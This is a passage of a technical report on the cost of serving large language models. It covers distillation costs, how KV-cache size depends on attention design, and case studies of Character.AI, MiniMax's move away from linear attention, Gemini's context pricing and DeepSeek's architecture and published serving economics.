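Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3.5. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 12.8% of the questions in a knowledge test correctly, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor. When it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 80% of the time instead of declining to answer. A search tool can supply missing facts, but processing the search results adds to the cost of each answer.

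Small differences in accuracy between models grow over long tasks. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) model the chance of completing a multi-step task as the success rate for one step raised to the power of the number of steps. If the MMLU-Redux scores above were success rates per step, gpt-oss-120b would complete a 20-step task 15% of the time and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 9%, although their scores are only two points apart. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the true gap may be smaller.

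A service can keep a large model for the requests that need it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day in which a router divided 80 million requests between four small models on Apple chips and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 on an H200. A perfect router would send 81% of requests to the small models and cut costs by 74%. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time would cut them by 59%, a factor of 2.4. These savings are far below 58-fold, but they don't reduce quality, because misrouted requests go to the large model. However, the large model ran with only 16 requests per batch, and larger batches would make it cheaper to run and reduce the savings.

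### The cost of training and teachers

Inference prices may not cover the cost of training a small model or its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that a developer who has no teacher and needs only one student should train that student without distillation. Distillation is worthwhile when a teacher already exists or has other uses, as Google's large Gemini models do.

Using an existing teacher costs money too. A 70-billion-parameter teacher performs about 140 billion operations to process one training token, while training a 3-billion-parameter student on that token takes 18 billion. Running the teacher and training the student on 9 trillion tokens would cost about $2 million on H100s that rent for $2 an hour and reach 40% of their peak speed. Training the teacher from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would add about $9 million. These estimates exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

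How much the $2 million matters depends on how much people use the student. Spread over a quadrillion tokens, it comes to $0.002 per million, which is negligible compared with the $0.06 per million that Together.ai charged for Llama 3.2 3B. For a specialised model that processes only 10 trillion tokens in its lifetime, it comes to $0.20 per million, more than three times that price.

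## Attention redesigned to use less memory: Character.AI and MiniMax

Replacing a large model with a small one reduces the weights a server has to read. In long conversations, however, most of the data it stores and reads is the KV cache, whose size depends on how the model's designers arranged attention. For each token of context, the cache takes up

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

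The head dimension is the length of each key or value, usually 128 numbers.

Each request needs its own cache until its answer is complete, so the cache limits how many requests a server can hold at once. In *A brief history of KV cache compression developments*, Alderson calculates that with conventional attention, the cache for one 128,000-token conversation with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 340 GB. The eight H100s in the worked example have 500 GB left after the weights, so they could hold only one such conversation. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) calls memory capacity "usually the binding constraint" on generating text.

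Quantization reduces the last term of the formula. Reducing the other terms changes the model itself, so only a developer who trains the model can do it.

### Ways to shrink the cache

In conventional attention, every head has its own keys and values. The new token contributes a third list of numbers for each head, the query, which the head compares with the stored keys. In 2019, Noam Shazeer at Google proposed multi-query attention, which keeps separate queries but gives all heads in a layer the same keys and values. A model with 64 heads per layer then needs a cache one sixty-fourth as large. Sharing limits how much the heads can specialise, which can make the model worse. Grouped-query attention, used in the quantization example, is a compromise that divides the heads into groups, each sharing one set of keys and values.

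Sliding-window attention limits a layer to the most recent tokens, perhaps 1,024, so the server can discard older keys and values. Most models that use it keep full attention in some layers so they can still look up distant tokens. One layer can also reuse the cached keys and values of another.

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a memory of fixed size. Ordinary attention turns the relevance scores into fractions that add up to one, which it can do only by comparing the query with every key. Linear attention leaves out this step, so the sum can be rearranged:

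output = Σ (query · keyᵢ) × valueᵢ = query × Σ (keyᵢ × valueᵢ)

The sum on the right does not contain the query, so the server can add each token's contribution once and then discard the token. If each key and value has 128 numbers, the sum is a table of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, even after a million tokens. An ordinary head stores that many numbers for 64 tokens.

Because everything goes into one table, new entries interfere with old ones. Recent versions try to limit this. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one of them, Kimi Delta Attention. It looks up what the table already holds for a key, writes only the difference from the new value, and lets old information fade. It still can't retrieve an individual token exactly, so nearly all large models with linear attention are hybrids that keep full attention in a minority of layers.

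Here is the worked example again, with 8,192 tokens per request and 16-bit numbers. The row for linear attention assumes 32-bit tables, which the server reads and rewrites for every token.

| Attention design | Memory per request | Requests in a full batch | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 key-value heads | 21.5 GB | 23 | $4.57 |
| 8 key-value heads | 2.7 GB | 186 | $0.57 |
| 8 heads, linear attention in three of four layers | 0.92 GB | 541 | $0.24 |
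| 8 heads, 1,024-token windows in five of six layers | 0.73 GB | 687 | $0.15 |
| 1 key-value head | 0.34 GB | 1,490 | $0.09 |

Going from 64 to 8 key-value heads cuts the cost of a token by a factor of eight on the same chips with the same software. In the earlier versions of the example, continuous batching and paged memory together cut the cost by a factor of 3.0, and eight-bit numbers cut it by a factor of 2.3. But developers adopted grouped-query attention early. Meta's Llama 2 70B already had eight key-value heads in July 2023, so the change can explain little of the fall in open-model prices that Gundlach and colleagues measured from April 2024.

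In the last row, the multiplications take about 30 milliseconds per step and reading the memory takes 24. Arithmetic is now the limit, so shrinking the cache further would not make each step faster.

### Character.AI's 33-fold saving

Character.AI runs a service in which people chat with invented characters. In June 2024 it reported that its serving costs had fallen by a factor of 33 since late 2022. It was handling more than 20,000 requests a second by then, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. Park (2024), in *Character.AI*, reproduces most of the company's account, which names these changes:

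| Change | Lever | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention in all layers | Architecture | Cache 8 times smaller than with the grouped-query attention of most open models |
| Windows of 1,024 tokens in five of six layers | Architecture | No separate figure |
| Cache shared between layers | Architecture | Cache 2 to 3 times smaller |
| Eight-bit weights, activations and cache | Quantization | No separate figure |
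| Caches kept in the servers' main memory between messages | Hardware-aware engineering | 95% cache rate |

According to Character.AI, the three architectural changes made the cache more than 20 times smaller without lowering quality. They can't be credited with a factor of 20 out of 33, or 86% on a log scale, because the two numbers have different baselines. The factor of 33 is relative to Character.AI itself in late 2022, while the eightfold saving from multi-query attention is relative to other developers' models. Shazeer, who invented the method, co-founded Character.AI, so the company may well have used it from the start, in which case it contributed nothing to the 33-fold fall.

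A cache 20 times smaller would also cut the cost per token by less than a factor of 20. In the worked example with eight key-value heads, the cost would fall by a factor of 7, from $0.57 to about $0.08 per million tokens, before arithmetic became the limit. Only once arithmetic was the limit would the faster arithmetic of eight-bit numbers help. An H100 calculates about twice as fast with them as with 16-bit numbers, which would lower the cost to about $0.04.

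Character.AI also kept caches between messages, so that its servers didn't have to process the whole conversation again each time the user wrote. The average message followed 180 earlier ones. If the 95% rate refers to tokens, the servers processed only a twentieth of their input from scratch. Keeping caches is engineering, but the architecture made it more practical by making each cache small enough for a server to keep thousands of conversations.

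The architecture also depended on engineering. When many heads share the same keys and values, a kernel that handles each head separately rereads the same data, which wastes much of the saving. Colfax's *FlashAttention-3 for Inference*, written for Character.AI's research blog, describes a kernel that packs the queries of several heads together, which Colfax says is necessary to use the chip's full memory bandwidth during decoding.

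Whether another company could copy the design depends on what its users need. Character.AI tested its windows on standard benchmarks and on finding a fact hidden in a long text. According to the software company ZenML, it chose multi-query attention after finding that this did not hurt user engagement much. Engagement is a sensible test for entertainment but gives little evidence about programming or legal work. Databricks trained its own models with windows and shared caches. It saw no loss in long-context ability when full-attention layers shared a cache, but too much sharing between sliding-window layers did harm. Popular open models were slow to adopt cache sharing. The first ones Raschka noticed, in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, were the small versions of Google's Gemma 4, released in 2026.

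Character.AI lost the ability to make such changes in 2024, when Google hired its entire pre-training team. Its next reported saving came from chips and serving software. AMD says that Character.AI doubled its throughput and halved its cost per token by moving to AMD chips in a new cloud environment. But AMD is describing its own customer, and it does not say how much of the gain came from the chips and how much from the engineering.

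### MiniMax tries linear attention and gives it up

The Chinese developer MiniMax used linear attention at large scale before most of its competitors. Seven in eight layers of its early 2025 models used it. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes their variant, lightning attention, which divides a text into blocks. It compares tokens directly within a block and represents all earlier blocks by the running table, so a GPU can process a prompt in large multiplications instead of updating the table token by token. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) notes that the design supported contexts of up to 4 million tokens. MiniMax kept the design for its reasoning model, which *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced in June.

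Four months later, MiniMax released M2 with full attention in every layer. M2 has 62 layers with eight key-value heads each, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). If each head has the usual dimension of 128, the cache takes up 254 KB per token at 16 bits, and a request that fills M2's context of 192,000 tokens needs about 50 GB. With full attention in only one layer in eight, the same request would need a little over 6 GB.

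In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax (2025) published on 30 October, the company's head of pre-training, Haohai Sun, gave quality as one of the reasons. He wrote that the hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax devised tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them, but could not be sure that the tests would predict performance in still larger models. Checking would have taken a great deal of computing, which Sun points out is what efficient attention is supposed to save.

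The other reason was software. Linear attention should become cheaper than full attention after a few thousand tokens, Sun writes, but only once engineers solve three problems:

- **Low precision.** Linear attention is far more sensitive to rounding. A cached key is rounded once, while the table changes with every token, so errors can build up.
- **Prefix caching.** A server can cut an ordinary cache off at any token and reuse the part before it. It cannot work backwards from a table to an earlier state.
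- **Speculative decoding.** When the large model rejects a draft token, the server can delete its keys and values, but that token has already altered the table.

These gaps could cancel the whole saving. The agent in the section on serving software makes 30 requests and sends 735,000 input tokens without prefix caching, or 39,000 with it. If it runs on the worked example's model with eight key-value heads, writes 500 tokens per request, and input costs Erdil's $0.11 per million tokens, the task costs 3.0 cents with full attention and prefix caching. A hybrid with linear attention in three of four layers costs 1.2 cents with prefix caching, but 8.9 cents, about three times as much as full attention, if its serving software lacks prefix caching.

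Other sources confirm that the software was missing. When vLLM (2025) added support for the hybrid model Qwen3-Next in September, it still listed automatic prefix caching for hybrid models and running prefill and decode on separate servers as future work. In *MiniMax M2*, tscholak, a developer who had worked with linear attention that year, describes obscure build errors, an afternoon spent looking for compatible software versions, and serving software that lacked chunked prefill, speculative decoding or prefix caching. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka agrees that cheaper attention is less attractive if it prevents the reuse of earlier work.

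The evidence on quality is weaker. To support its choice, MiniMax reports scores for sliding windows but none for linear attention. On a test of finding the most common words in a text, a version with windows matched full attention at 32,000 tokens but fell from 90% to 72% at 128,000. After fine-tuning, it solved 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.7% for full attention, though it did better on some other agent tests. MiniMax made these versions by converting models that had started training with full attention. Sun suspects that the heads that look up distant tokens form early and are hard to change with later training. If so, the experiment is evidence against converting a model, not against training one with windows from the start, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

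### The hybrids that kept linear layers

Alibaba and Moonshot reached the opposite conclusion in the same months, and both chose three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. Nvidia's Nemotron models combine attention with Mamba, a related design that also has a fixed-size memory. The table shows how many times faster two of these hybrids ran than models with full attention.

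| Comparison | 4,000 tokens | Beyond 32,000 | 128,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next against Qwen3-32B, prefill | Nearly 7× | Over 10× | | |
| Qwen3-Next against Qwen3-32B, decode | Nearly 4× | Over 10× | | |
| Kimi Linear against the same design with full attention | About 1× | | 4.0× | 6.3× |

Most of Qwen3-Next's advantage at short lengths comes from its mixture-of-experts design rather than from linear attention. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion. The growth of the advantage with length, by a factor of at least 2.5 in decode, is better evidence of what linear attention contributes. The linear layers don't account for all of that growth, though, because the models also differ in their number of layers and key-value heads. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* adds that the gain "depends highly on the implementation".

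Kimi Linear offers a cleaner comparison because Moonshot AI trained the hybrid and a full-attention version with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. The full-attention version used latent attention, which already compresses the cache. *Kimi Linear* (2026) reports similar speeds for both on short requests of 4,000 tokens, but at a million tokens the hybrid takes 1.84 milliseconds per token instead of 11.48. The hybrid design shrinks the cache at most fourfold, and *Kimi Linear* attributes the larger speedup to bigger batches. The hybrid also scored higher, with 51.0 against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro and 84.3 against 81.3 on a long-context test. This doesn't refute MiniMax, because Kimi Linear has only 48 billion parameters and MiniMax's own hybrids had also looked good until they were scaled up.

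*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) found a smaller saving in a test on vLLM, a program used to serve models. It converted two existing models into hybrids with the same three-to-one ratio and compared them with the originals. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrids needed about a quarter of the memory, but their throughput at the highest number of simultaneous requests was only about twice as high, which roughly halves the cost per token.

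Sliding windows can save at least as much memory as linear attention. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares three designs of about 7 billion parameters at 256,000 tokens. Full attention uses 32 GiB of cache. Using linear attention in three out of four layers reduces this to 7 GiB, and using very short windows in most layers reduces it to 5 GiB.

The smaller cache of a hybrid model also lets a host connect separate prefill and decode servers over ordinary Ethernet instead of the specialised network that full attention requires. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) measured how fast a prefill server produces cache data for prompts of 32,000 tokens. The rate was about 60 gigabits a second for MiniMax-M2.5, which kept M2's full attention, and 4.7 gigabits a second for MiMo-V2-Flash, a sliding-window hybrid.

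### How the software caught up in 2026

Most serving software manages requests by their KV caches (*KVBuffer*, 2026), so developers had to rebuild much of it to support linear attention. The most detailed account of this work concerns Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with 69 linear-attention layers and 24 latent-attention layers, which Moonshot released in July 2026. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how SGLang's developers worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to solve two of the problems on Sun's list.

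For prefix caching, SGLang saves copies of the tables at intervals. When a new request shares only part of an earlier text, the server goes back to the nearest copy and recomputes the tokens after it. For speculative decoding, SGLang at first saved a copy of every table after each draft token, which used so much memory that it limited the number of requests. Now it saves only the inputs to each update. Once the large model has checked the draft tokens, SGLang starts from the last saved table and repeats the updates for the accepted ones. This needs about 1/32 of the memory and gives exactly the same result.

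SGLang also had to store two different kinds of data. On each of eight GPUs, the tables take up about 54 MB per request, while the latent cache takes 27 KB per token. When each had a separate area of memory, the operator had to guess the mix of requests in advance, and one area could fill up while the other had space. SGLang now offers an area that both can share. Based on SGLang's figures, the tables take up as much memory as latent attention in the same 69 layers would need for about 700 tokens, so the hybrid saves memory on anything longer.

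Progress on vLLM was similar. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* reports that vLLM's prefix caching for hybrid models now finds more than 95% of reusable tokens with fourteen simultaneous requests and contexts of up to a million tokens. It describes a fix for short-lived sliding-window data, which had been pushing useful long-context data out of memory. About a year earlier, vLLM had no automatic prefix caching for hybrid models.

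So part of the saving from hybrids was only theoretical in 2025, and engineers made it achievable in 2026 without changing the idea behind the models. A log share cannot divide the credit fairly here. In the agent example, prefix caching cuts the hybrid's cost by a factor of 7, but counting the architecture last would credit the architecture with the whole drop from 3.0 to 1.2 cents.

Alibaba and Moonshot kept linear attention in their large models. Alibaba used the hybrid design from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), and the preview of Qwen4 combines linear layers with sparse attention, in which each token reads only selected parts of the cache. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) classified 58 model releases by their attention. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with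 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026 up to September. They counted models with sliding windows as hybrids, as well as those with linear layers. Of the eleven leading open models they list, five have linear layers and only one has full attention in every layer, as M2 did. All eleven can still look up individual tokens. The researchers work for Alibaba and chose the releases themselves. They caution that a design's popularity does not prove it is better.

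MiniMax gave up full attention too, but did not return to linear layers. Its M3 model, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) say they built it on grouped-query attention to reuse existing software and hardware as far as possible, which would avoid much of what Sun had complained about. In their test model, attention at a million tokens took 28.4 times less arithmetic, but decode was only 7.6 times faster, because choosing which data to read takes time and reading scattered data is less efficient. The server still has to store every token's keys and values, so sparse attention by itself does not let it hold more requests in memory at once.

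MiniMax reports on M3's model card that the model decodes 15 times faster than M2 with a context of a million tokens. M2 was built for contexts of at most a fifth that length, so no M2 customer saw a saving of that size.

### Inferring the cache from Gemini's prices

Google does not publish the size of Gemini's cache, but its prices may indicate it. Gemini 3.1 costs 50% more per token when the context exceeds 200,000 tokens. In his blackboard lecture with Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope suggests that this is roughly where reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. Extra context adds little to Google's costs until that point, after which every further token makes each step slower.

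If the batch is large enough to make reading the weights negligible, setting the two times equal gives

cache bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (operations per byte × context length)

Pope guesses 100 billion active parameters and uses 300 operations per byte, which gives 100 billion ÷ (300 × 200,000), or about 1,670 bytes. The roofline calculation for the H100 used two operations per parameter, which would double the result to about 3.3 KB. Both figures are much smaller than M2's 254 KB or Kimi K3's 27 KB.

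Pope considers his result plausible, though perhaps a little small. Gemini could reach it by sharing one full-length cache among many layers, as Character.AI did, or by using sparse attention to read only part of a larger cache. With sparse attention, Gemini could store much more than the estimate, which counts only the bytes a chip reads. The estimate also depends on a guessed number of parameters and on the assumption that Google based the threshold on cost. A company might instead choose 200,000 tokens because few customers exceed it.

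For models with known designs, the same reasoning gives the context length at which the cache, rather than arithmetic, starts to set the cost. At two operations per active parameter, that length is below 300 tokens for M2, which has 9.8 billion active parameters, and about 26,000 for Kimi K3, which has 104 billion. M2's experts save so much arithmetic that the cache sets the cost of almost any conversation. MiniMax charges its standard rate for M3 up to 512,000 input tokens, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M3 open-weight model with a million-token context challenges proprietary leaders*. That pricing is consistent with a model that reads only a small part of its cache at each step.

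## DeepSeek: a model designed around its chips

DeepSeek has combined a redesigned cache, mixture of experts, short number formats and its own serving software in one family of models. Its engineers chose the sizes of the models' parts to suit particular chips, an approach that Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) call "hardware-aware model co-design" in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. This makes it hard to divide the credit between engineering and model design in DeepSeek's case.

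| Model | Released | Parameters | Active per token | KV cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 67B (V1) | November 2023 | 67 billion | 67 billion | 389 KB |
| V2 | May 2024 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 69 KB |
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 70 KB |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | About 3.6 KB |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 8 billion in prefill, 16 billion in decode | 0.89 KB |

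*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the cache has shrunk 437-fold since the first model. The figures for the first three models assume 16-bit numbers, while V4.1-Flash stores its cache in 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers therefore account for at most a factor of 4, or 23% of the reduction on a log scale, and the rest comes from architecture.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with V2. Unlike grouped-query attention, it gives every head its own keys and values, but the server doesn't store them. For each token, the model computes one short list of numbers, the latent vector *c*, from which each head can calculate its key by multiplying *c* by a matrix *W*. Values work the same way. The server doesn't even have to rebuild the keys, because

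query · (W × c) = (Wᵀ × query) · c

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. It transforms the new token's query once and compares the result directly with every stored *c*.

For each token, every layer of V3 stores 512 numbers for the latent vector and 64 for its position. Over 61 layers at two bytes per number, that makes 70,272 bytes. Zhao and colleagues compare this with 328 KB per token for Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. If each of V3's 128 heads stored its own keys and values, the cache would be 4 MB per token, 57 times its actual size.

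Latent attention also makes better use of the chip. Conventional attention performs about one operation for each byte of cache it reads. Because all 128 heads work with the same latent vector, V3 performs about 240 per byte. DeepSeek trained and served V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Like the H100, it can perform about 300 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read a byte, so latent attention keeps its memory and its arithmetic units almost equally busy. On the H20, a later export chip with more bandwidth but only about a seventh of the arithmetic speed, the calculation would take more than six times as long as the reading.

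The first published gains combine the effects of several changes. According to 字母榜, DeepSeek reported that V2's cache was 93.3% smaller than that of its 67-billion-parameter predecessor and that its maximum throughput was 5.76 times as high. At 16 bits, the cache shrank by only 82%, from 389 to 69 KB. Quantization to about six bits per number brings it down to 26 KB, which accounts for the rest of the 93.3% reduction. Throughput also rose because V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token instead of 67 billion.

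### Eight experts out of 256

Most layers of V3 contain 256 experts, and a small network called a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for the dense Llama 3.1 405B. For both models, inference takes roughly a third as much computation as training, so V3's tenfold advantage should carry over to prefill.

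In decode, the advantage depends on the batch size. A server handling one request reads only the eight chosen experts in each layer. With more requests, each token brings its own choice of eight. If the router spreads tokens evenly, the share of experts that *n* requests need between them is

share of experts in use = 1 − (1 − 8/256)ⁿ

For 64 requests, this comes to 87%, so the server must read nearly all the weights even though each request uses only a small part of them.

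The table compares V3 with a hypothetical dense model of the same size. Both have eight-bit weights and run on chips with the H100's nominal speeds at $2 an hour. The costs are per million output tokens and leave out the KV cache and the network.

| Requests per step | Experts in use | Dense model | Mixture of experts | Saving from experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $111 | $6.20 | 18× |
| 64 | 87% | $1.74 | $1.52 | 1.15× |
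| 300 | 100% | $0.37 | $0.37 | None |
| 1,200 | 100% | $0.37 | $0.093 | 4× |
| 5,400 | 100% | $0.37 | $0.021 | 18× |

The dense model reaches its critical batch size at 300 requests. The mixture-of-experts model reads the same weights but does only an eighteenth of the arithmetic, so its cost per request keeps falling until the batch is 18 times as large. The mixture-of-experts design therefore saves a lot for a single user or a very large service, but almost nothing for a service in between.

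The single-user saving is useful in practice. Zhao and colleagues report that the program KTransformers runs the full V3 at almost 20 tokens a second on a roughly $10,000 server with one consumer GPU. The saving for large services is harder to achieve, because a batch of 5,400 requests needs far more cache memory than one server has.

### Spreading the experts over many chips

Expert parallelism gives each chip a few experts from every layer instead of a whole copy of the model. Each chip keeps the caches of its own users and runs attention for them. At every expert layer, it sends each token's intermediate numbers to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and those chips send back their results. An expert therefore processes tokens from the users of all the chips at once. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* explains that this greatly increases the batch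 size and makes the chips' multiplications more efficient.

The price is network traffic. Zhao and colleagues calculate the limit it sets for V3. Suppose each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Every token goes to nine experts, as a list of about 7,000 numbers that take up one byte each on the way out and two on the way back. Over a network that carries 50 GB a second, the traffic takes

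3 bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 numbers ÷ 50 GB/s = 121 microseconds

per layer. DeepSeek hides calculation time behind this traffic by splitting the batch in two, so that one half calculates while the data of the other half is on the network. Even if the calculation fits entirely into that time, two halves and 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds. No user can then receive more than 67 tokens a second. In one of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, where chips exchange 900 GB a second, the same calculation gives about 1,200.

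DeepSeek adapted the model to this bottleneck. V3's router can choose experts on at most four servers for each token, which limits how many copies of the token cross the slow connections between servers. Sending tokens to the experts in eight-bit numbers also helps. With 16-bit numbers, the maximum speed would drop from 67 to about 51 tokens a second. DeepSeek had trained V3 largely in eight-bit arithmetic, so hosts could run it in that format without the risks of rounding a model after training.

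### DeepSeek's cost disclosure of 2025

On 1 March 2025, DeepSeek published figures from one day of serving V3 and R1, the reasoning model it had built on V3. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats most of them, and The Decoder adds the number of servers and their cost.

| 27–28 February 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion, of which 342 billion came from stored caches |
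| Output tokens | 168 billion, at 20 to 22 a second per user |
| Average context per output token | 4,989 tokens |
| Throughput of an eight-chip server | 73,700 input or 14,800 output tokens a second |
| Average number of servers in use | 226.75 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $87,072 |
| Revenue if every token were billed at R1's price | $562,027 |

The revenue exceeds the cost by 545%, so profit is 85% of revenue. DeepSeek called this margin theoretical because it gave away many of the tokens through its website and app, and charged less for V3 than for R1. The cost covers rented GPUs but not staff, training or storage. It also leaves out servers during the night hours when DeepSeek moved them from inference to research and training. A host without other work for its idle machines would have had to count those hours as a cost of inference.

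The cost per token is more informative than the margin. The whole day's cost, including processing all input, was $0.52 per million output tokens. Decode alone cost about $0.30 per million. Under ideal conditions, the worked example's 70-billion-parameter model, with eight key-value heads and DeepSeek's average context length, would cost $0.35. DeepSeek ran a model almost ten times as large for slightly less, in a real service and at the same rental price.

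The figures also show that DeepSeek's batches were large enough to benefit from the experts. Each chip produced 1,850 tokens a second, or about 21 per user, so it served about 88 users at once. DeepSeek's decode groups had 144 chips, so about 12,700 requests shared each step. Splitting these requests into two halves still leaves about 6,300 in each, more than the 5,400 at which the full saving from experts returns.

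Latent attention made those batches possible. The caches of 88 users take up about 31 GB per chip. With caches like those of Llama 3.1 405B, the same users would need 227 GB, almost three times the chip's memory, so each chip could serve only a quarter as many users. With such small batches, using experts would save less.

Outsiders came close to DeepSeek's throughput within weeks. In May 2025, the developers of the serving software SGLang ran DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s with expert parallelism and separate prefill and decode servers. They reported 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second per server for prompts of 2,000 tokens. DeepSeek had reported 73,700 input tokens a second per server, or about 32,000 without those read from stored caches. SGLang's numbers are higher partly because its benchmark had short contexts and constant traffic, but they still make DeepSeek's believable.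 The developers also measured up to five times the output they got on the same hardware with tensor parallelism, the usual method of splitting every matrix across the chips.

### Sparse attention in V3.2

Latent attention makes each token's cache smaller, but the server still reads the whole cache for every new token. V3.2, from December 2025, reads only part of it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small extra component, the lightning indexer, that scores every earlier token:

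score of token s = Σ (weight × max(0, index query · index key of s))

The sum runs over the indexer's few heads, and both the weights and the index queries depend on the new token. The model then applies its full attention only to the tokens with the highest scores. *IndexCache* (2026) reports that the model selects 2,048 tokens. It also reports that DeepSeek first froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer to match how full attention was distributed across tokens, then trained everything together.

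At 128,000 tokens of context, V3 reads 9 GB of cache for each new token. V3.2 reads about an eighth as much: 0.14 GB for the chosen tokens and about 1 GB of index keys, if each key takes up 128 bytes per layer. Most of that is for the indexer, which still looks at every token. *IndexCache* also finds that the indexer accounts for a significant part of the work of attention in long contexts, and proposes letting several layers share one selection. Sparse attention saves nothing in a conversation of 2,000 tokens.

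V3.2 helps separate the effects of model design and hardware-aware engineering because sparse attention is its only architectural change from the last version of V3.1. When DeepSeek released an experimental version in September 2025, the company halved its price for new input and cut its price for output by three quarters. The change in architecture probably explains much of that, though a price cut doesn't show how much the cost of running the model fell.

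### What V4 changed

According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources V4 large language model series* (2026), DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two versions, Flash and Pro. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Both versions accept a million tokens of context.

V4 also shrinks the cache by merging the entries of neighbouring tokens. In some layers, it merges the entries of a few tokens into one, using a weighted average whose weights the model learns, and then selects the most relevant merged entries, as V3.2 does with unmerged ones. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. Every layer also keeps the entries of the most recent tokens unmerged, since these tend to matter most. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache, while V4-Flash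 needs 10% and 7%. The computation estimates give less weight to operations on shorter numbers, so they include savings from quantization.

The parts of the new cache differ in size and in how long the server must keep them, which breaks the assumptions of PagedAttention. So DeepSeek wrote a new memory manager and designed its attention kernel together with the cache layout.

DeepSeek also rewrote the software that runs the experts. A single kernel now processes them in small groups, and while it computes one group, the network delivers the tokens for the next. In DeepSeek's tests, this ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without the combined kernel.

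Whether the network can keep up depends on the shape of the experts. Let *h* be the length of a token's list of numbers and *d* the inner width of an expert. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that each expert performs 6*hd* operations on a token, for which the network carries 3*h* bytes:

operations per byte sent = 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d

V4-Pro's experts have a width of 3,072, which allows 6,144 operations for every byte sent over the network. A chip in a GB200 rack can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. At that speed, the chip needs 810 GB a second of network bandwidth to run V4-Pro, and the rack provides 900 GB. V3's experts have a width of 2,048, so the chip would need 1,220 GB a second. V3 also runs well on these racks because no chip sustains its peak speed, but V4's wider experts fit them better. V4 also removes the limit on how many servers a token's experts can be on.

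In V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, the first 20 layers process the whole prompt. The last 20 layers take their keys and values for long-range attention directly from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can skip them, which nearly halves the computation needed to read the prompt. Several layers also share one cache. For a million tokens, the long-range cache takes up 0.89 GB, compared with 389 GB at the first model's rate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the untuned model matches V4-Pro's untuned model in knowledge, reasoning and programming with a third of the parameters. It partly credits better training data for this.

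### DeepInfer

In October 2026, DeepSeek released much of its serving software under the name DeepInfer. Riley (2026) reports in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that one cluster running V4.1-Flash handles 155 trillion tokens a day, worth $38 per GPU-hour at off-peak prices. The February 2025 figures come to about $13 per GPU-hour at R1's prices.

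*38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*, from Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技), points out that the $38 is token volume multiplied by list price. DeepSeek has not disclosed the cluster's hardware, its costs or how many of the tokens customers paid for. Most of the 155 trillion are probably cached input tokens, which take hardly any computing. According to 龙's *DeepSeek开源推理框架，社媒测算推理毛利率或超95%*, an investor who posts as Zephyr assumed that share was 97%, which would leave fewer than 5 trillion tokens a day for the cluster to compute.

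Zephyr put DeepSeek's gross margin at 84% if hardware costs $6 per GPU-hour and 96% if it costs $1.50. At $7.80, which Signal65 used as the average rent for a B200, the margin would be about 79%. 龙 notes that energy, networking, storage and maintenance also affect the profit.

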